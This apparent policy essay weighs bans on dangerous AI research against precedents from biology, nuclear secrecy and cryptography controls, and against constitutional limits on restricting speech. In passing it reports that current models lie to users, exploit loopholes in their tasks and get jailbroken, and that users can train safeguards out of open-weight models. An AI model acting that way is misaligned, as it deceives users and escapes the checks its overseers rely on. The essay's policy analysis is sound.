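### When should reviewers forbid a project?

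A simple rule is to forbid a project if its expected harm is greater than the expected benefit of allowing it:

**p × H > (1 − p) × B**

Here p is the chance that the project leads to serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit people would lose without the project. The two sides of the formula are equal when p = B / (B + H).

Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit. The break-even chance is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

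| Chance of serious harm | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.00 | Nearly equal |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | Forbid |

Two careful reviewers could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about p and so reach opposite decisions. Doubling the estimated benefit would only raise the break-even chance to about 0.2%.

A single reviewer's uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%, just above the break-even point, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% estimate. The rule therefore forbids the project, even though the reviewer is 90% confident that p is well below the break-even point.

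Reviewers could not take p from published estimates of the risk from AI, because those estimates describe AI development as a whole, and a reviewer needs the part of the risk that forbidding one project would remove. Scher and colleagues, for example, quote Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. If a risk of 10% came equally from 100,000 projects, each would contribute one in a million. But a few projects probably account for most of the risk, and reviewers do not know which. Forbidding a project also prevents little harm if somebody else would soon make the same discovery.

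If the harm is human extinction, the rule becomes almost impossible to apply. For a project that would save 1,000 lives, the break-even chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today is about 1 in 8 million. No reviewer can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred million, but the rule would forbid the project at the first risk and allow it at the second. A reviewer who assumed one in a million by default would forbid nearly all AI research, including much that nobody seriously fears.

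The rule is more useful for comparing a ban with safeguards. If strict isolation cut the chance of harm from the project with a 1% risk to 0.05%, but reduced the benefit by a fifth, the expected harm would fall from 10 to 0.5, while the expected benefit would still be about 0.8. Controlled research would then be better than either a ban or no restriction. This holds only if the danger comes from the experiment itself rather than from what the researchers learn.

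### Should safety research be exempt?

Some researchers think safety work needs frontier models because certain problems appear or get worse only as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support, since more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help with weapons. Researchers who studied only weak models might have missed both problems. A more ambitious argument is that capable AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI's former Superalignment team had this goal, and Anthropic has a team working towards it. On this view, a ban without an exemption could delay the work that would allow governments to lift it.

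Opponents reply that an exemption would make the ban ineffective, because a laboratory could present almost any project as safety research. Ren and colleagues describe several reasons this already happens. People tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team did it, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. It can also happen without anyone lying, since the people who developed learning from human feedback sincerely cared about safety and their method still helped to start the commercial race.

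Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can safely automate the research. Early systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems, while systems capable enough to solve them would be more dangerous to build. They call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". Their argument is strong against building much more capable models in the hope that they will solve the problem, but weaker against using models that already exist.

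The treaty would leave those models available, and there is still plenty to study in them. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not stopped current models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or being jailbroken. An exemption could therefore cover particular activities, such as examining existing models or testing their safeguards, whoever does the work. Training a more capable model for safety research would need individual approval. Researchers would learn less about future systems, but this exemption would be much harder to abuse than one for anything labelled safety research.

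New safety methods would still be difficult to classify. A regulator could require researchers to test the same model before and after applying a method, and treat the work as controlled if general capability rose. Learning from human feedback might well have passed this check. When OpenAI first applied it to GPT-3, the resulting models did slightly worse on several standard language tests, so a reviewer could have concluded that the method sacrificed a little capability for safety. Less than a year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with the same method.

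## How has biology restricted dangerous experiments?

Biologists and governments have tried several times to stop experiments before anyone knew how dangerous they were. Supporters of a halt in AI often cite these cases. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter listed human cloning, heritable genome editing and gain-of-function research as work that society had paused. Restrictions have held best where scientists agreed on a narrow limit and depended on public funding. Frontier AI research only partly meets those conditions.

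### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the work.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that in July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers called for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria a kind of resistance gene that their species lacked. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Because the moratorium named laboratory procedures, researchers could tell whether it covered their plans without predicting the results.

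Roughly 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the two principles they adopted: every experiment's design should include containment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

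The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the country, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories (P4). For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. An NIH advisory committee wrote the rules, and each funded institution had to set up a biosafety committee to oversee its own experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that these committees need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Western Europe followed without a treaty. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, European advisers compared the American guidelines with a British set and left each country to choose between them.

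Borderline work was hard to classify because nobody knew how large the risks were. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could find out "without experimenting". NIH scientists carried out one of the most feared experiments in a P4 laboratory, where they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. As such evidence accumulated, NIH loosened the guidelines from 1978 onwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments.

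Researchers mostly followed the rules. The best-known breach came in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. It had been racing other groups towards a valuable drug, and AI laboratories constantly face similar pressure.

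Some people see Asilomar as a warning against moratoriums. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* argues that biologists have repeatedly called for bans after imagining a worst case, and that "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did". That is fair about recombinant DNA, where the early fears now look exaggerated. But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and NIH removed most of the later rules once experiments showed that it could do so safely. A decades-long halt to AI would do far more harm if the fears behind it proved wrong.

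### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless. In 2011, however, news emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in 2012. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for a wider group of experiments. It has since changed its definition of the dangerous work three times.

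| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Enhancing pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | Review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Enhancing pathogens likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease, plus a second category of risky experiments on listed agents | Review before funding |
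| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Any of seven outcomes, with any harmful biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal funding |

The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects, and over the next three years NIH exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The MERS work shows how a reasonable definition can block research meant to protect people. The MERS virus does not readily infect ordinary mice, so scientists who wanted to test vaccines tried to adapt it to them. That made the virus more harmful in a mammal, which the pause forbade.

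By 2021 the health department had reviewed only three projects under the 2017 framework. There may have been very little dangerous work to review, but outsiders could not tell, because the definition was narrow and NIH staff decided which projects to refer. NIH did not refer a grant that supported research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, and people still argue about whether it should have.

In May 2024, the government widened its policy from highly virulent pathogens to those that cause moderate disease, and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement came more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason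 (2025) there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. Meanwhile, NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Creating resistance is one of the seven outcomes, and researchers who study an antibiotic often grow bacteria that resist it to learn how the drug works.

#### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. They come almost word for word from a 2012 policy, which covered only 15 agents and toxins and required oversight of such research but did not ban it. The new policy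 covers any microbe that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials.

The list of outcomes therefore covers much of ordinary microbiology. Biologists routinely add a resistance gene to bacteria to pick out the cells that took up new DNA. This fits the list if the bacteria can cause any disease. Whether the experiment is allowed then depends entirely on the clause about consequences, which requires the kind of prediction that the 1974 moratorium avoided. Reviewers must also weigh the possible benefits of work that contributes to vaccines and treatments. The draft AI treaty has the same difficulty with research that would "materially advance" superintelligence.

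The treaty's drafters could borrow the policy's threshold for how likely an outcome has to be. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it technically possible yet highly unlikely. This threshold is still open to argument, though less so than "materially".

Researchers must state in writing whether their work might meet the definition. An independent body reviews borderline projects, normally within 90 days, and recommends funding only for those that fall outside the ban. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no concern. If it audited a random quarter each year, someone who filed one false statement a year would have a 68% chance of being audited at least once in four years (1 − 0.75^4). A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes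 dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy relies mostly on that loss of money. It recommends that institutions without federal funding follow similar rules but cannot compel them, and it states that stopping all such research would require a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that federal policy generally does not cover private research, apart from the rules on possessing certain listed agents. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, so a researcher may design a dangerous virus on a computer but may not use federal money to make it.

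In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The delays have already done some damage. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency had issued guidance and the review body existed. The deadlines for those steps fell in October and November 2026, so a harmless project could wait well over a year to be cleared.

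### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one because it would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. The 38 scientists included some who had hoped to create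 mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

They recommended forbidding research that aims to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to block two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins, so that anyone who tried to create the bacteria would still face several difficult and expensive stages. They proposed no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs.

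Adamala and colleagues also rejected allowing mirror bacteria under strict containment. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but once the bacteria existed, someone else could fairly easily remove that dependence. Developers of AI models with public weights have a similar problem, since users can train the safeguards out of the models.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned such projects and that several American funders now refuse to support them. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for clear international "red lines" before the technology becomes feasible, which it expects to take at least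 a decade. The American funding ban of July 2026 explicitly includes the creation of mirror organisms.

No government or scientific body had imposed a general moratorium by February 2026, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. Fady told Ireland that a rule against work leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial, but that other red lines were much harder to draw. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in a cell, and a mirror version would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror organism much closer. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

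Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks the danger is overstated. He told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and not survive well. Yet he suggested at a 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. People can sometimes agree on a limit to research even when they disagree about the size of the risk. Other speakers at the workshop stressed that the evidence was thin, and one thought it too early to choose particular safeguards.

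### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. In 2015, UNESCO's bioethics committee wanted to allow gene editing only for medical reasons and only if it did not change descendants' genes (UN News, 2015). Scientists at an international summit that year called it irresponsible to make heritable changes before resolving the safety questions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent the girls from catching the virus from their father. A third child was born later. A journalist exposed the project just before the announcement, partly through a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several foreign scientists had known about He's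 plans and some tried to dissuade him, but none stopped him.

Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade genetic changes to embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. The court therefore convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and it gave two colleagues lighter sentences. It also found that the group had forged ethics documents. Under a new offence that took effect in March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can get up to three years in prison in serious cases, and three to seven years in especially serious ones.

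The law forbids implantation, but scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory under separate rules. Many other countries draw a similar line. In 2019 a group of scientists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium only on clinical uses, meaning edits to sperm, eggs or embryos "to make genetically modified children" (reproduced in Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). The line is easy to understand, and a court can establish whether implantation took place. But the line does not slow the research that makes editing easier. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for pregnancies with edited embryos, yet in 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

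The only confirmed gene-edited children are the three from He Jiankui's experiment. The prohibition is easier to maintain because few people badly need the procedure, as couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their embryos instead.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and even fewer could attempt to make a mirror cell today. Similarly, only a handful of organisations can afford frontier training, but a university group has enough compute for much of the research into better methods. In this respect, a cap on training resembles the biological restrictions more than a ban on research does.

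Public funding is an even weaker means of control. Five years without federal grants could end a biologist's career, but private companies pay for most frontier AI. Copying the 2026 biology policy would mainly restrict academics, who are the least able to train a dangerous model. Controlling supplies might work better. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, and NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* proposes that suppliers of specialised materials and software screen their customers. AI chips suit this approach well because they come from very few factories and, unlike bacteria, do not multiply. Controlling chips would work much less well against research that needs only a few of them.

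Agreement among scientists may be the hardest condition to meet. Mirror-life researchers gave up one of their own goals after examining the risks. Many AI researchers also fear catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely it is and whether a ban would help. AI companies also depend on the next model for revenue. The biologists at Asilomar had less to lose. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use, although the biologists expected practical uses to follow.

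Critics can fairly add that these precedents concern things that are unusually easy to give up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that mirror bacteria are easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has built them, they promise little benefit, and they would bring no obvious strategic advantage. Advanced AI is closer to nuclear weapons on the last two points. Governments expect it to make them richer and stronger, and a country that abstained might fall behind one that did not.

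Biologists can also name specific events to prohibit, such as implanting an embryo or assembling a mirror cell. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's gradualist view, AI may have no equivalent. Testing is easier in biology too. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a proposed method of detecting mirror organisms by the way light twists as it leaves a stained sample. Researchers have not tried it yet, but they could develop it on ordinary cells, because a mirror cell should give the reverse signal. Nobody knows how to calibrate a test for superintelligence on a harmless system.

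Advocates of an AI ban can still learn from how the mirror-life scientists chose their limits. The scientists worked backwards from the organism they feared and looked for steps where researchers could stop without losing much useful science. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports a similar argument from an adviser to the Geneva foundation, who preferred a few narrow red lines to a framework meant to anticipate every danger. In AI, the closest equivalent to the mirror ribosome may be a system that can carry out AI research without people. It would be useful and might do no harm itself, but it could make the feared outcome much easier to reach. Biologists have not settled whether to forbid the ribosome, even though nobody has built one. Under a similar ban, AI companies would have to give up partly automated research, which they already use every day.

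## Can governments keep dangerous knowledge from spreading?

The biological restrictions work mainly by forbidding procedures. Forbidding AI methods is harder, because anyone who knows a method can write it down, teach it or send it abroad. The United States has tried to control this kind of knowledge twice, first about nuclear weapons and then about cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. In both cases, secrecy delayed the spread of knowledge, often by only a few years. Nuclear weapons have stayed rare for much longer, mainly because they need materials that are very hard to make.

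### Born secret

Information usually becomes classified when an official decides it should be, but American law makes nuclear weapons data secret by default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, "Restricted Data" included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power, until the government decided to release it. Congress rewrote the act in 1954, partly to allow a private nuclear power industry. The new version let officials release anything that posed no "undue risk" but kept secrecy as the default.

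The definition covers data no matter who produced it. The government interprets this to mean that a physicist who works out a weapon design at home, without ever seeing a secret document, has created classified information, known as "born secret", and may not share it.

The practice predates the law. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic energy information in the wartime Manhattan Project was born classified, and that officials gave little thought to principles for releasing it until near the end of the war. The bombing of Hiroshima was the first major release, because it showed every other government that a fission bomb would work.

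Officials now use detailed guides to decide which nuclear information to classify. Under Department of Energy rules from 1997, they presume that basic science, such as mathematics and physics, is unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are classified. For anything in between, they consider whether the information is already widely known, whether publishing it would help other countries get nuclear weapons, and whether the public would benefit.

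A list of presumptions like this would make the draft AI treaty's article on research easier to follow, but it would be harder to write for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear officials can leave most of physics unrestricted because weapon design is a specialised subject, whereas the AI methods that worry the treaty's drafters are often general ones that students learn.

The government has rarely used the rule against private work. It did so in 2001, when it classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium developed by Silex, an Australian company. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls the rule "constitutionally questionable", and the one case that might have settled whether it is constitutional ended before doing so.

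### The Progressive case

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. When the magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the government sued.

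In March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that stopped publication until the court decided the case. He accepted that the article was not a manual, since a country would also need a large industry and many skilled people. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a country build one sooner. He considered wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom to publish a smaller harm than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute to nuclear war.

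The secret came out before the year ended. The government had mistakenly declassified reports with similar information, and a researcher found them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day because the design was already public, and the magazine published the article that November.

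No appeal court ever ruled on whether the government may classify ideas that a private citizen works out from public sources. The case also exposed a practical weakness of such rules, because by going to court the government confirmed that Morland's guesses were largely right. A regulator who forbade a paper on AI training would likewise signal that its contents were largely right.

### The fight over cryptography

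Until the 1970s, serious work on codes in the United States took place mostly inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which is based on the same idea and still protects much of the internet.

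In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the main professional society for electrical engineers, warning that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer was worried enough to advise that Hellman, who had tenure, present the work of two of his students in their place.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency considers disclosure a danger to national security. Each secrecy order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had designed without secret information. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980),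 a House committee report, covers invention secrecy, cryptography and the born-secret rule together. The dispute with academics ended in a compromise that let authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The arrangement faded during the 1980s.

Export rules on encryption lasted longer. The State Department listed encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, so anyone sending strong encryption abroad needed a licence. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

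Bernstein won in the district court and, by two votes to one, in the appeal court in May 1999. The judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend their decisions in court. The appeal court then withdrew the ruling for a rehearing by a larger panel. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules to let people publish most encryption source code after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003 without a binding decision from the appeal court, much as the Progressive case had.

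### Why control failed

Other people kept making the same discoveries. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented the essentials of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret, but the Americans found them independently a few years later.

The rules were also easy to get round, because they required a licence for source code on a disk but not for the same code in a printed book. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, printed its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

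Most important, businesses needed strong encryption. The version that American companies could freely export typically used 40-bit keys, which have 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke such a key in three and a half hours by trying combinations on about 250 university computers. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many combinations, and foreign companies could sell products that used one. The Clinton administration had proposed a compromise in 1993, the Clipper Chip, which encrypted messages but let the government hold spare keys. As Castro recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up.

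The export controls kept strong encryption out of many consumer products for much of the 1990s, which presumably helped the NSA. They also left many websites vulnerable years after any law required weak keys. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick these sites into using leftover export-grade keys.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

AI has reopened the dispute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, but later findings did, and the companies have treated those findings very differently.

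*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

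It is still unclear who stopped what. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputed accounts of a pause.

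In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers did not share them. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause.

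The NSA may want to go further. The Reuters sources described draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see significant findings first. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work, which would resemble the born-secret rule. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) notes that the NSA's legal authority to impose restrictions is unclear.

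Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, partly agrees. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully and that defenders may need time to respond, but it distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without that interest would say the same.

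The evidence so far supports Goldwasser's view on containment, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months. A pause also uses up any lead a country has. One Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead.

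Goldwasser's argument is weaker when applied to AI research in general. A flaw in a cipher exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so finding it early lets people replace the cipher. A method for training a more dangerous model does not reveal a flaw that others can repair. Publishing it may help safety researchers prepare, but it also gives everyone the method.

### When is research speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and it clearly covers scientific papers. The Supreme Court is especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, because the court has held that treaties cannot override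 constitutional rights.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an experiment is speech. Governments can regulate conduct in a laboratory, such as how scientists handle radioactive material. If conduct also expresses something, the Court applies the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card. The government's reason must be important and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must restrict no more expression than necessary.

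That test would treat the two senses of "unsafe" research differently. A law requiring isolation for experiments like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in would address a danger that comes from the agents, not from anyone's ideas. A law forbidding a small, harmless experiment because the result might teach people to train models cheaply would also regulate conduct, but its purpose would be to stop people from learning and sharing something. A judge might well treat that second law as a restriction on speech.

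Code is harder to classify because it both explains a method to people and makes a machine carry it out. A second appeal court agreed in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeal court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It did so because the order targeted what the program did.

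Legal scholars disagree about how far this reasoning extends to AI. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that no person is communicating through those outputs. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute model weights, because people do not read weights for ideas the way they read source code.

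All three arguments concern models and their outputs. It is much easier to argue for protecting a paper in which people explain a training method to other people. If an AI agent discovered the method and wrote the paper, the paper might have less protection under Salib's argument, though a person who chose to publish it could still claim to be speaking.

| Rule | What it restricts | Likely difficulty in an American court |
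|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Conduct | Small |
| Isolation for dangerous tests | Conduct | Small |
| Ban on releasing model weights | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Ban on small experiments because of what people might learn | Conduct, in order to limit knowledge | Considerable |
| Licence to publish source code | Speech and function | Considerable |
| Ban on publishing or teaching a method | Speech | Severe |

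The article on research in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty reaches the last row of the table because it would require governments to prevent teaching and publishing as well as experiments. The Sanders-Casar bill is nearer the top because it forbids AI systems. A request such as the NSA's raises a different problem, because officials may ask a company to stop but may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on their behalf, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

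### How clear must a ban be?

Under the vagueness doctrine, a law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal laws and to laws that might deter people from lawful speech.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would easily survive a vagueness challenge. A ban on research that would "materially advance" superintelligence is much less likely to. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk. The court said it did not doubt laws that apply such a standard to actual conduct. A prosecutor could therefore argue that an AI law concerns real projects, but the court would still have to estimate a project's effect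 on a system that does not exist.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem of vagueness by punishing only people who knew what they were doing. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's broad phrase about information "relating to the national defense" because the act also required bad faith. Judge Warren rejected a vagueness challenge to the Atomic Energy Act in the Progressive case, where the magazine knew the government's view before it published. A regulator could give AI researchers similar notice by issuing binding answers in advance, but requiring researchers to ask before publishing would bring back the problem of prior restraint.

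### Germany

Germany's constitution explicitly protects research, unlike the American one. Article 5 makes "research and teaching" free and gives parliament no general power to restrict them, so parliament can restrict them only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life or health. In practice, this leaves parliament considerable room. Creating human embryos for research has been a crime since 1991. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields, and accepted that parliament could act before scientists had settled how large the risks were.

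German judges require a restriction to be proportionate, which means that it can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that its benefit justifies the burden. A ban there on publishing an AI method would not face the American presumption against prior restraint, but its supporters would have to show that it could work. That would be difficult if researchers abroad were likely to publish the same method within months.

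### What this means for AI methods

AI methods are easier to copy than bomb designs. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer is about a dozen pages long. nanoGPT, a free teaching program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines a working GPT-type model in about 300 lines of code. Universities everywhere teach this material, and no government could now withdraw it, so a ban could apply only to methods not yet published.

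Governments and companies can keep new methods secret for a while. These cases give a rough idea of how long:

| Secret | Who matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| American design for a two-stage hydrogen bomb, 1951 | Soviet Union, with a test in 1955 | Nearly 5 years |
| GCHQ's version of RSA, 1973 | MIT researchers, 1977 | Over 3 years |
| OpenAI's training method for its o1 reasoning model, announced in September 2024 | DeepSeek, which published its own method in January 2025 | 4 months |

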